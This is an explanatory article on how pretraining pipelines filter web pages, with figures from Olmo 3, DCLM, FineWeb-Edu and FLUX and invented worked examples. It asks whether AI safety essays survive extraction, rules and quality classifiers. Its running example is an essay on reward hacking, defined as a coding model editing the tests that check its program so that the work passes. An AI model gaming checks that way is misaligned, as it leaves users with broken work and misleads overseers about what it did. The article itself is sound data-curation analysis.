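# Document-level and span-level filtering of training data, and which AI safety writing survives it

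## How a web page becomes training text

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it in stages. In the first and largest, called pretraining, they run the model on trillions of words of general text and adjust its internal numbers so that it better predicts what comes next. The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it produces a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens before it (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*).

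Most pretraining text comes from the web, and much of the web is unsuitable, so developers filter it. Document-level filtering keeps or discards a whole page. Span-level filtering removes only parts of a page, which can be paragraphs, lines (line-level filtering) or single tokens (token-level filtering). The choice matters most for pages that mix good writing with junk. AI safety writing means research, essays and forum discussion about the risks of AI and about making AI systems do what people intend. It often appears on mixed pages like these because other sites repost it in full or excerpt it among links and advertisements.

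### The path of a page

A crawler is a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds. A few companies run their own, but many datasets start from Common Crawl, an organisation that has published snapshots of the web since 2007. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that one snapshot contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, gathered in two weeks. Of those addresses, 0.7 billion were new to the archive, so a developer who combines many snapshots starts with many pages that were saved more than once.

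**Extraction.** The crawler saves HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page. Extraction turns that code into plain text and is meant to leave out boilerplate, which is the menus, link lists, notices and advertisements around the main text. Because it removes blocks within a page, it is a kind of span-level filtering, though developers seldom call it that. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version of each page, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too much boilerplate, including menu text. They trained otherwise identical models on 28 billion tokens each, one on Common Crawl's text and one on text from a dedicated extraction tool, and the second scored clearly better. *FLUX* (2026) describes a trade-off between how many tokens a tool keeps, how clean they are and how much computing the job takes. The AI developer Reflection wrote its own tool because, according to its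 *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), open-source ones often damage or drop mathematics and code.

**Heuristic filters** are fixed rules that need no trained model. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects typical ones. The rules used for the 2021 model Gopher require a page to have between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and no more than 30% duplicated lines. Heuristic filters nearly always keep or remove whole pages, even when a rule measures something smaller. For example, a page that fails the Gopher rule on duplicated lines is removed entirely. Some pipelines also have line-level rules, which delete a bad line and keep the lines around it.

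**Quality classifier.** This step also works on whole pages. A small trained model scores how closely each page resembles chosen examples of good text. Developers then discard pages that score below a threshold, or keep the score for later use.

**Deduplication** removes repeated or nearly repeated text. It usually compares whole pages and keeps one from each group of copies, though some pipelines also cut repeated passages from the remaining pages.

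The last step is **sampling**, in which the developer decides how much of the surviving text to train on and how often to repeat it. For the open model Olmo 3, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 quality tiers. They dropped the lowest 40% of each topic and repeated the best tiers up to seven times. A page that passes every filter can therefore still be left out of training, or be included several times.

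Token-level filtering happens after these steps, during training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) is the main source on it.

### How much text disappears

Commercial developers rarely publish document counts for each step. These counts are available for Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code along with the model. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. Rules and a language filter cut these to 38.7 billion before any deduplication across pages.

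| Step | Unit of decision | Documents removed (billions) | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked web addresses | page | 2.3 | 0.9% |
| Too short or too long | page | 103.4 | 40.42% |
| Too many symbols, too few letters | page | 56.5 | 22.1% |
| Repetition within the page | page | 32.1 | 12.53% |
| Line rules | line, then page if too little is left | 7.1 | 2.79% |
| Not English | page | 6.2 | 2.44% |
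| Too many suspect sentences | page | 9.3 | 3.65% |
| Quality classifier | page (score only) | 0.0 | 0.0% |

The removals add up to 216.9 billion, which is 3.0 billion more than the difference between the starting and final counts, so the figures are accurate to within a percent or two. They also depend on the order of the rules, because a page that is both too short and full of symbols counts only toward whichever rule ran first. The classifier removed nothing at this stage, but Ettinger and colleagues used its scores later, at the sampling step.

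Deduplication then reduced the pool of 38.7 billion documents in three passes. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, removing near copies left 9.8 billion, and cutting repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The last pass barely changed the number of documents but removed 14% of the text, as expected of a span-level step. The final training mixture contains 4.51 trillion web tokens from 3.15 billion web documents, about 1.2% of the documents the pipeline started with.

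Much of the discarded 99% was near-empty pages, spam and copies, but the counts do not show how much good text was removed with it. Two other teams have evidence that standard rules can discard useful text. Reflection ran the usual Gopher-style rules over the mathematics, programming and science pages it had chosen for its Beam model. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of the three groups, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced one cause to a rule that discards pages with too low a share of letters, which catches pages full of formulas. They loosened this rule and two others, dropped five more, and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip the rules entirely. Their version kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, while the traditional rules would have kept 12.7 billion.

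Neither team looked at safety writing. Most of it is ordinary prose, so a rule about letters should affect it less than it affects a page of algebra. Technical alignment posts with many equations or code listings are more likely to be affected. Both points are inferences from how the rules work.

Pipelines also put the steps in different orders:

- Ettinger and colleagues apply rules first, then deduplicate, then score and sample.
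- Penedo and colleagues apply one set of rules, deduplicate, and apply more rules.
- Reflection removes exact copies first, which took 245 billion raw pages down to 97 billion. It then removes near copies, and only after that applies rules and classifiers.
- *FineWeb2* (2025) puts deduplication before filtering as well. Its usual place is last, because it takes so much computing, but the early position let the developers see the effect of each filter on the finished dataset.

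The order of the steps makes survival rates hard to compare, because a filter's rate depends on what earlier steps removed. Li and colleagues' rules kept 87.3% of documents, against roughly 15% for Olmo 3's rules and language filter. Part of that gap comes from looser thresholds. Part also comes from earlier steps, in which Li and colleagues removed exact copies, pages in other languages and blocked addresses, cutting the pool from 184.9 billion documents to 39.1 billion. In *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese pages, 1.65 billion documents remained after extraction, 731 million after the rules and 148 million after deduplication, so deduplication removed a larger share of its input than the rules did.

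### Removing poor text and removing a subject

The filters described so far remove poor text. Developers also filter to keep a model from learning about a subject, such as the biology behind dangerous viruses. They use the same word lists, classifiers and thresholds for both purposes, sometimes in the same pipeline. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that runs a classifier for sensitive content alongside rules for quality and repetition, so a well-written page can pass the quality rules and still fail the check for sensitive content.

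Filters differ in which mistakes the developer can tolerate. Two measures describe these mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged text that was rightly flagged, and recall is the share of the target text that the filter flagged. If 100 pages in a collection are about viruses, and a filter flags 120 pages of which 90 are about viruses, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. Moving the threshold usually raises one measure and lowers the other, because a filter that flags more pages catches more of its target and more of everything else.

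Developers filtering out low-quality text can tolerate a fair number of misses, because each one leaves only one more bad page among billions, whereas a false positive discards good writing. Li and colleagues judged each of their filtering rules by its precision, the share of discarded documents that were in fact low quality, and report 90% for the whole set. In the same sample, the rules kept between 90% and 95% of high-quality documents.

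When a filter targets a subject, missing a relevant page is a more serious error than removing a harmless one, since a model may learn from the few pages that slip through. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that knew little about biological threats, so they deliberately removed too much. The stricter version of their filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. On their test sets the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% or 58%, depending on the set, so roughly half of what it flagged was off target. It removed 8.42% of all documents in the pretraining data. Rechecking flagged documents with a classifier reduced the share removed from the later training data from 9.36% to 4.96%, but let more of the targeted documents through.

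*DETER* (2026) describes two errors that this kind of filtering can make. It can miss a document, which then stays in ordinary training, or it can wrongly remove useful text from neighbouring fields. The second error applies directly to safety writing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed AI discourse, which is all text about AI systems, from news and fiction to safety research, to study how such text affects a model's behaviour. Its keyword filter favoured recall over precision and flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, which shows how much text a broad filter on this subject can remove. The researchers considered the filter probably unsuitable for production models, and their use of it is not evidence that commercial developers remove safety writing in this way.

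A classifier's precision can also be far lower than developers would expect from its name. As an audit, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) relabelled 975 documents that a safety classifier had put in its most severe class. It confirmed 2.7% of them as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms were spam, source code, safety data sheets and pages with words related to piracy. The project added short reflections to flagged documents rather than deleting them, so a false alarm only put a needless comment on a harmless page. Deleting pages based on the same scores would have removed mostly harmless text.

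### An invented example: one essay on three pages

The numbers in this example are invented. They stay the same wherever the example returns, so that different filters can face the same pages.

Take an essay of 2,000 tokens on reward hacking. The term refers to an AI system that earns a high score on the measure used in its training without doing what its designers wanted, as when a coding model edits the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. The essay appears on three pages:

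| Page | Text from the essay | Other text | Total tokens | Essay's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the original | 2,000 | 100 of boilerplate | 2,100 | 95% |
| B, a mirror | 2,000 | 600 of menu before it, 1,400 of comments and links after it | 4,000 | 50% |
| C, an aggregator page | 400 (an excerpt) | 600 of menu before it, 1,000 of links and advertisements after it | 2,000 | 20% |

A mirror is a second site that republishes another site's full text. An aggregator page collects excerpts, summaries or links from other sites.

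The example assumes the unfavourable case, in which extraction left the boilerplate in. A good extraction tool would strip most of the menus and links, making page B look much more like page A.

All three pages are long enough to pass the Gopher rule on length. A document-level filter must either keep all 4,000 tokens of page B, half of them junk, or drop the whole page. A span-level filter could in principle keep only the 2,000 tokens of the essay. If page A is also in the crawl and survives filtering, dropping page B removes only a second copy of the essay. If the crawler never reached page A, dropping page B leaves only the 400 tokens of the essay that appear on page C.

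A filter against AI discourse would treat the pages more alike. A keyword list that flags the essay on page A would also flag it on page B, and would probably flag the excerpt on page C, since a few matching words are enough. If the filter removes whole pages, flagging the excerpt would also remove the 1,600 tokens of menu, links and advertisements on page C.

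## How a quality classifier scores a page that mixes good text with junk

Whether pages B and C survive a quality classifier depends on how it combines the parts of a page into one score. Published details of two open datasets, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, show two ways of doing this. DCLM's classifier averages over every word on the page, so junk lowers the score wherever it appears. FineWeb-Edu's classifier reads only the beginning of the page, so the position of the junk matters more than its amount.

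### DCLM: an average over the whole page

DataComp-LM (DCLM) is a research project that compares ways of building training data. Its main dataset has 4 trillion tokens from 3 billion web documents. The team applied heuristic filters, deduplicated the pages, and then ran a quality classifier built with fastText, a small, fast program for sorting text into categories.

A fastText classifier learns from two sets of examples, one labeled good and one labeled bad, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the sets DCLM used. The good set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, with questions and top-voted answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The bad set was a random sample of web pages, including good ones. The score therefore measures how much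 a page resembles a helpful answer to a question rather than ordinary web text.

This choice of examples may count against essays. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages with surprising scores from a fastText classifier in the same setting. It suggests the classifier may have learned to treat news articles and other prose not in question-and-answer form as low quality. This is an interpretation of individual cases, without an error rate.

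The classifier scores a page in four steps:

1. It splits the page into words and also lists every pair of neighbouring words.
2. It looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, for each word and each pair.
3. It averages these vectors into a single vector for the page.
4. It compares that vector with learned weights for the two categories and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

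Everything before the final conversion is addition and multiplication, so each word or pair contributes a fixed value v, positive if it is typical of the good pile and negative if it is typical of the web sample. For a page with N words and pairs:

log-odds = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. A value of 0 means 50%, +1 means 73%, and −7 means about 0.1%. If a share s of the page is essay text with an average value of E, and the rest is junk with an average value of J, the formula becomes:

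log-odds = s × E + (1 − s) × J

This treats tokens as words and ignores the few pairs that straddle a boundary between essay and junk.

*FLUX* gives DCLM's threshold as 0.018112, or −3.99 in log-odds. DCLM keeps pages even when the classifier gives them only a 2% chance of belonging with the good examples. The threshold is a cut-off in a ranking, so a page that passes is not necessarily good. The preview of *Zyda 2*, a dataset that includes DCLM pages, shows a forum question about a Mac backup disk with a fastText score of 0.1126. Its text opens with a leftover site notice inviting visitors to take a two-minute tour. If that score comes from DCLM's classifier, the page scored about six times the threshold even with the notice included.

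For the invented pages, assume log-odds of +1 for essay text and −7 for junk. These two values are invented as well.

| Page | Essay's share | Log-odds | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the original | 95% | +0.62 | 0.65 | keep |
| B, a mirror | 50% | −3.0 | 0.047 | keep |
| C, an aggregator page | 20% | −5.4 | 0.0045 | drop |

Page B passes even though half of it is junk, because the essay only has to make up about 38% of the page. A page with the full 2,000-token essay can therefore contain about 3,300 tokens of junk before the filter drops it. A page with the 400-token excerpt can contain only about 660, so page C, which has 1,600, fails.

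Junk lowers the score out of proportion to its share of the page, because the classifier averages log-odds before converting them into a probability. The essay text alone would score 0.73 and the junk alone 0.0009. Page B scores 0.047, well below the midpoint of 0.37.

Modest changes to the invented values change the decisions:

| Essay log-odds | Junk log-odds | Break-even share | Page A | Page B | Page C |
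|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −7 | 38% | keep | keep | drop |
| +1 | −5 | 17% | keep | keep | keep |
| −1 | −7 | 50.1% | keep | drop, narrowly | drop |

The last row is the worrying one if the classifier does mark down prose that doesn't answer a question. Page A survives in all three rows, so the original is much safer than its copies under this kind of scoring.

Whatever the true values are, the formula implies that moving the menu from the top of the page to the bottom would hardly change the score, and that doubling both the essay and the junk would not change it at all. Better extraction would raise the score. If it stripped the 1,000 tokens of links and advertisements from page C, the excerpt's share would rise to 40%, and the page would pass with the original values.

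DCLM extracts text with Resiliparse, which keeps more of each page than Trafilatura, the tool used for FineWeb. *FLUX* reports that Resiliparse produced 54.6 billion English tokens from a set of crawl files, while Trafilatura produced 35.5 billion from the same files. A small model trained on Trafilatura's text scored higher on benchmarks (43.3% against 40.9%), so some of the extra text was probably boilerplate. DCLM's classifier is therefore more likely than FineWeb-Edu's to receive pages like B and C with their menus intact.

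### FineWeb-Edu: a score for the opening

FineWeb-Edu is the part of the FineWeb dataset that a classifier rated as educational. It has 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

Its training examples came from a language model's judgements. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 random FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reprint the prompt, which awards points one at a time:

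- The first point requires only some basic information on an educational topic, and advertisements do not rule it out.
- The second is for text that touches on education but may be disorganised or mixed with other material.
- The third requires coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula, though some extraneous material is allowed.
- The fourth and fifth require a clear style, little or no irrelevant material, and content that is not too advanced for grade school.

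Junk therefore lowers a page's score in the labels, before any small classifier is trained on them. Advanced content also lowers the score. Penedo and colleagues aimed the prompt at grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers. An essay on reward hacking could lose points for its difficulty even if the page contained no junk.

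Running a model of Llama's size over all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so the team trained a smaller one to imitate its scores. They started from an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that reflects its content. This one has 110 million parameters and is about the size of BERT, an early language model that developers still use for classification. They left the embedding model unchanged and trained only a linear formula on top of it, using 410,000 of the scored pages:

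score = w · e(first 512 tokens) + b

Here e is the vector from the embedding model, and w and b are the learned numbers. Penedo and colleagues rounded the result to a whole number and kept pages that scored at least 3, so a raw score of 2.5 is enough. They tested the classifier on the other 50,000 pages, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82%. This measures how well the classifier agreed with Llama about which pages should score at least 3, not whether Llama's scores were right.

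The 512-token limit comes from the embedding model. In *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, a thread on the classifier's discussion page, divonysus asked what happens to longer pages. Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, replied that it cuts them off at the model's context length, the most text the model can process at once. The classifier never receives the rest.

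Processing more text would have taken a lot of compute. Scoring FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 processors even with the limit. *FLUX* reports that a BERT-sized classifier took 1,290 minutes to process 100 billion tokens, while a fastText classifier took 30 minutes.

The first 600 tokens of pages B and C are menu, so the classifier would receive 512 tokens of menu and none of the essay, and both pages would almost certainly fail. Page A has only 100 tokens of boilerplate, so even if all of it came first, 412 of the 512 tokens would be essay. DCLM's classifier would keep page B, but FineWeb-Edu's would drop it because of a menu that makes up 15% of the page.

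If extraction removed page B's menu, the classifier would receive 512 tokens of essay text, and the 1,400 tokens of comments and links at the end could not lower the score. FineWeb's extraction tool is meant to remove menus, so real mirrors probably score better than page B. The 512-token limit can also let a whole page into the dataset when it opens with a good paragraph but continues with thousands of tokens of spam.

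The embedding model processes the first 512 tokens together, so the effect of a line of menu text on the score depends on the text around it. There is therefore no fixed share of junk within those tokens at which a page goes from passing to failing.

### How much style affects the score

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether educational classifiers respond to a page's style as well as its content. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told it to keep every fact, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two NVIDIA classifiers that use the same embedding model and so have the same 512-token limit.

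| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rewritten pages that newly pass at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The FineWeb-Edu figure is about 7% in the paper's abstract and 6% in its results section. Both are large compared with the roughly 9% of FineWeb's tokens that FineWeb-Edu retains. At a stricter threshold of 4, the FineWeb-Edu classifier still let through about 1% of the rewritten pages.

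Some pages' scores changed much more than the averages. A customer's review of a chocolate tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds up to a pass, although the rewrite added no information about the tea. A blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson on binary code, already presented as teaching material, barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.15.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas and scored them with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Science was among the highest-scoring areas. Average scores rose after rewriting in every area, so the effect isn't limited to reviews and chatty blogs. In books and literature, the 25th percentile score of the rewritten pages was almost as high as the median score of the originals.

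The experiment does not completely isolate style, because a rewrite could also raise the score by turning scattered notices into connected sentences or by moving the substance of a long page into the first 512 tokens. But the tea review is short and had no menu to remove, so style alone can be worth two points. Much safety writing consists of first-person blog and forum posts, and this result suggests that such a post would score lower than an encyclopedia entry with the same facts, although the study did not test safety writing specifically.

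The labels are part of the problem. Three master's students rated each of 100 pages using the same prompt as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers chose pages whose scores changed most under rewriting, so the gap may well be smaller on typical pages.

### What filtering with a classifier improves

Models do better on common benchmarks after this kind of filtering. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Using FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. DCLM reports a larger effect for its own dataset. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens scored 50.8% on MMLU with DCLM's data and 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu.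 Those two datasets also differ in extraction, rules and deduplication, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the classifiers.

The gains come with a shift in subject matter. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu had more pages on education, history and culture than FineWeb, and fewer on business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while the model trained on FineWeb was better at predicting general web text and discussion sites such as Reddit. Safety writing appears in both kinds of text, as papers and as forum threads.

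In *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that similarity between the kept pages and the classifier's good examples does not adequately explain the benchmark gains. They trained classifiers to separate a large web dataset from several sets of good examples, including DCLM's pairing of OpenHermes with Explain Like I'm Five. For each classifier, they trained models with 350 million parameters on progressively smaller shares of the pages, keeping the highest-ranked. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on the easier half of ARC. If the kept pages had also become more like the good examples, the models should have become steadily better at predicting those examples, but they usually improved at first and then got worse. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered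 web text.

The reason lies in what the score measures. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of good and web examples, the score of a text x is:

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good is how common such text is among the good examples, and p_web is how common it is on the web. The ranking depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose tutorials make up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the web, while worked proofs make up 2% of the good examples and 0.2% of the web. Tutorials are five times as common as proofs among the good examples, but they score 0.67 and proofs score 0.91. Filtering by this score favours text that is rare on the web, and a strict filter keeps only text that resembles the most unusual part of the good set.

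Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one good set, made up of scientific blogs and papers, into ten parts by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, models got better at predicting the highest-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring part was also the most useful for the benchmark, so accuracy could rise while the fit to the whole set declined.

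They also compared the classifier with importance sampling, which picks web pages so that the selection as a whole resembles the good set. Models trained on the importance-sampled pages predicted the good set better, but when the good set was a general collection of instructions, models trained on the classifier's selection scored higher on benchmarks. They conclude that the classifier helps mainly by removing bad text. That fits the steep penalty for boilerplate in the invented example, since menus and link lists are very common on the web and nearly absent from collections of answers.

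Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the score behaves like quality in a more basic sense. They made bad data by shuffling the words in some documents. Models trained on data with less shuffling usually did better, even on the more heavily shuffled data, than models trained on that data directly. Data ranked by a classifier showed no such pattern, which they take as a sign that the score has more to do with style and subject than with quality. The models were small, and benchmark results at that size are noisy, but the mathematical argument about ratios does not depend on size.

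Length can also distort the score. One set of good examples, OpenOrca, contained shorter texts than the web dataset, and its classifier learned to score short pages higher. Restricting the good examples by length did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the web examples. A classifier based on the scientific collection did not have the problem. A mirror with a long comment section could therefore score lower under some classifiers because of its length, even if the comments were good.

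### Scoring parts of a page and combining classifiers

One way to reduce these errors while still making one decision per page is to divide the page into chunks, score each separately, and use the highest score. Suppose DCLM's classifier scored chunks of 512 tokens, with the original invented log-odds. Some of page B's chunks would contain only essay text, so the page's score would rise from 0.047 to 0.73. Page C's second chunk would contain the whole excerpt and only 112 tokens of junk, raising the page's score from 0.0045 to 0.32. The filter would keep both pages and all their junk, including the 1,600 tokens around the excerpt on page C.

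Scoring a page by its highest-scoring chunk also gives long pages more chances to pass by mistake. If each chunk of spam had a 2% chance of passing, and the chances were independent, a spam page of 20 chunks would have a 33% chance of passing. A developer who switched to this rule would need a higher threshold.

The classifiers for Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), a dataset of text from PDF files, score the first 2,048 tokens of each document. If a document is longer than 10,000 characters, they also score the last 2,048 tokens and keep the higher score, so text in the middle of a long document doesn't affect the result.

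On page B, the first reading would cover the 600 tokens of menu and 1,448 tokens of the essay, so 71% of it would be essay text. The second reading would be only 32% essay because of the comments. It would therefore add little, and most of the improvement over FineWeb-Edu would come from the longer window. The second reading would matter more for a document that opens with a long table of contents or pages of legal notices. Page C would fit inside the first window, and the excerpt would still be 20% of the text.

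Hugging Face compared classifiers with different prompts and thresholds on these documents, and a version of the original educational prompt did best. A revised prompt that gave credit for graduate-level and expert material performed almost the same as no filtering, and worse than no filtering at stricter thresholds. The company suggested this may be because none of its benchmarks tested expert knowledge. A developer who chooses a filter using school-level benchmarks has little reason to choose one that keeps advanced text, which affects technical writing of every kind.

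A classifier can also average the scores of a page's parts instead of taking the highest, and two teams tested averaging on a simpler task, identifying a page's language. *FLUX* compared a single score for the whole page with an average of its lines' scores, weighted by length. In one of its illustrations, a page with 400 bytes of English and 600 of French scored 0.70 for English as a whole but 0.38 as an average, so only the whole-page method kept it at a threshold of 0.65. On real crawl data, whole-page scoring kept 49.4 million documents and averaging kept 47.0 million, and the model trained on the whole-page selection scored slightly higher (41.9% against 41.4%). For PDFs, Hugging Face found that averaging over pages worked slightly better than scoring the full document. Both tests are only weak evidence about quality scores.

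Another option is to use more than one classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025) pairs DCLM's classifier with a second fastText classifier, whose good examples are synthetic text and pages that a language model rated as educational. *FLUX* also uses two and keeps a page if either of these holds:

- its score from DCLM's classifier is at least 0.025119, or
- its score from a classifier called BETR is at least 0.76.

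BETR is a fastText classifier trained to recognize web pages that resemble benchmark questions. Its developers embedded about a million pages and the training questions from nine benchmarks, then scored each page by its highest similarity to any question. They drew about 100,000 good examples from the top 10% of pages and an equal number of bad examples from the remaining 90%.

The developers tried five pairs of thresholds on 100 billion tokens. The pair they chose kept 26.88% of the tokens, and the resulting model had the highest average benchmark score, 50.65%. Two other pairs, which used DCLM's original threshold of 0.018112, kept 31% and 33% of the tokens and scored 50.25% and 50.12%. These differences are small, and the test favours BETR because BETR's questions came from the same nine benchmarks that the developers used to score the models. An earlier comparison from the same company,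 *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), has the same weakness. In that comparison, BETR scored 53.8%, compared with 51.37% for DCLM's classifier and 51.28% for a BERT classifier based on Llama's scores.

The near tie between the last two suggests that a larger classifier is not necessarily better. *Fasttext vs BERT* compared the two types more directly by giving both the same good examples from MMLU. The best results came from a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on BERT's top 20% of pages, ahead of fastText's top 20%. Neither comparison measured results separately for pages that mix good text with junk.

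For such pages, a second classifier helps if it scores the good text higher than the first one does. An essay that loses points with DCLM's classifier for not being an answer might do better with one trained on educational prose. The junk still affects the score, because a second fastText classifier also averages over the whole page. BETR's threshold of 0.76 corresponds to log-odds of about +1.15, so the good text on a half-junk page would have to raise the log-odds by clearly more than the junk lowers them. Under *FLUX*'s rule, page B would still pass on its DCLM score, since 0.047 is above the stricter threshold. Page C could pass only on its BETR score, which four-fifths of its text would lower unless an earlier step had removed the junk. *FLUX* has such a step, which deletes boilerplate lines before either classifier runs.

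## Removing junk lines and keeping the rest of the page

Developers can remove junk before a quality classifier runs, either during extraction or with filters that delete lines. An essay on a cluttered page is then more likely to survive, but the line filters for Olmo 3 and FLUX drop the whole page if they have deleted too much of it.

### Extraction makes the first cut

*FLUX* compares Resiliparse and Trafilatura with Apex, the FLUX team's own tool. For each tool, the team trained a model with 530 million parameters on 10.6 billion tokens of text that the tool extracted from the same 10,000 crawl files.

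| Tool | English tokens kept (billions) | Average benchmark score | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 54.6 | 40.89% | 6.6 |
| Apex | 54.0 | 41.23% | 4.3 |
| Trafilatura | 35.5 | 43.30% | 47.3 |

Trafilatura scored better but took eleven times as much computing time as Apex. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the scores don't reflect the 19 billion extra tokens that the other two tools kept. The FLUX team chose Apex for its speed and yield, and relied on later filters to remove the remaining junk.

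Apex divides a page into regions and measures three things about each: how much text it holds per HTML element, how much of that text is inside links, and how deeply the region is nested in the page. It keeps a region only if all three values pass. In the invented example, page B's menu would be almost all links, so Apex should remove it. The comments are ordinary prose, so they would probably stay. Page C is harder because if its excerpt is in the same region as a long list of links, Apex could discard both.

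The choice of tool can therefore decide whether a page survives. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) describes running DCLM's pipeline on text from Resiliparse, Trafilatura and a third tool, jusText. The three runs kept substantially different pages, as one would expect if leftover junk lowers some pages' scores. Combining the three sets raised the number of tokens by up to 71% without hurting benchmark results, and worked better than loosening the classifier's threshold to get the same amount of text.

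The ranking of the tools also changed with model size. Resiliparse did worse than the other two with a 1-billion-parameter model but better with a 7-billion-parameter one. FLUX's test used an even smaller model, so Trafilatura's lead there may not hold for large models.

### Rules that delete lines

C4, a dataset that Google researchers built from Common Crawl in 2019, made line rules popular. Some of its rules delete a single line, and others drop the whole page. The last column of the table below gives examples, inferred from the rules, of what each rule could remove from a technical post.

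| C4 rule | Removes | Intended target | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five words | line | menu items, buttons | headings, short replies |
| No punctuation at the end | line | menus, captions | equations, list items |
| Mentions "Javascript" | line | notices asking visitors to turn it on | a paragraph about a JavaScript bug |
| Contains a curly bracket | page | source code | any post with a code listing |
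| Contains a word from a list of obscenities | page | pornography | a post quoting a model's abusive output |

A "line" in extracted text is often a whole paragraph, so one mention of JavaScript can remove a hundred words. The curly-bracket rule is much harsher because it removes the whole page. Besides code, it catches LaTeX, the language in which most researchers type mathematics. A fraction in LaTeX is written `\frac{a}{b}`, so if extraction leaves the source text in place, a single fraction removes the page.

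Suppose the invented essay on reward hacking includes a short JavaScript test that a model rewrote so that the test would pass. The curly-bracket rule would drop pages A and B, including the original essay. The aggregator's page C would pass this rule if its 400-token excerpt stopped before the code and nothing else on the page had a curly bracket.

Developers still use filters of this kind. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German language model, names FineWeb and RedPajama-V2 as recent datasets with C4-style filtering. The line filter for the model's training data deletes repeated lines, lines that are mostly digits or capital letters, and lines that use certain keywords too often. It also limits the proportion of profane words, so a single one no longer removes the page.

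For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues deleted lines and paragraphs that had too many digits or contained stock phrases such as "items in cart" or "read more...". They then discarded any page that had lost too much. This step removed about 12% of the pages that reached it.

Ettinger and colleagues check length, symbols and repetition before they clean any lines, so a mixed page can fail because of junk that the next step would have deleted. A rule that deletes lines containing "read more" can also remove useful text, because the link often follows an excerpt on an aggregator page and extraction may put both on one line. FLUX avoids some of this damage by applying its version of the rule only to lines of ten words or fewer.

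### A classifier for single lines

Fixed rules miss junk that doesn't match a pattern. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) trained a classifier to find it, starting with 20,000 pages from the finished FineWeb dataset.

GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, labelled the pages in batches of up to 15 consecutive lines. It marked each line as clean or described what was wrong with it, making up new labels when needed, and produced 547 labels. The researchers then relabelled lines as clean if their label appeared only once or covered mostly good lines. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, sorted the remaining 382 labels into eight categories of junk, with some manual corrections.

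| Category | Share of 328,472 lines |
|---|---|
| Clean | 86.24% |
| Formatting, style and errors | 4.00% |
| References and citations | 2.67% |
| Promotion and spam | 2.23% |
| Contact details | 1.19% |
| Navigation | 1.01% |
| Technical specifications and metadata | 1.00% |
| Legal notices | 0.91% |
| Offensive content | 0.74% |

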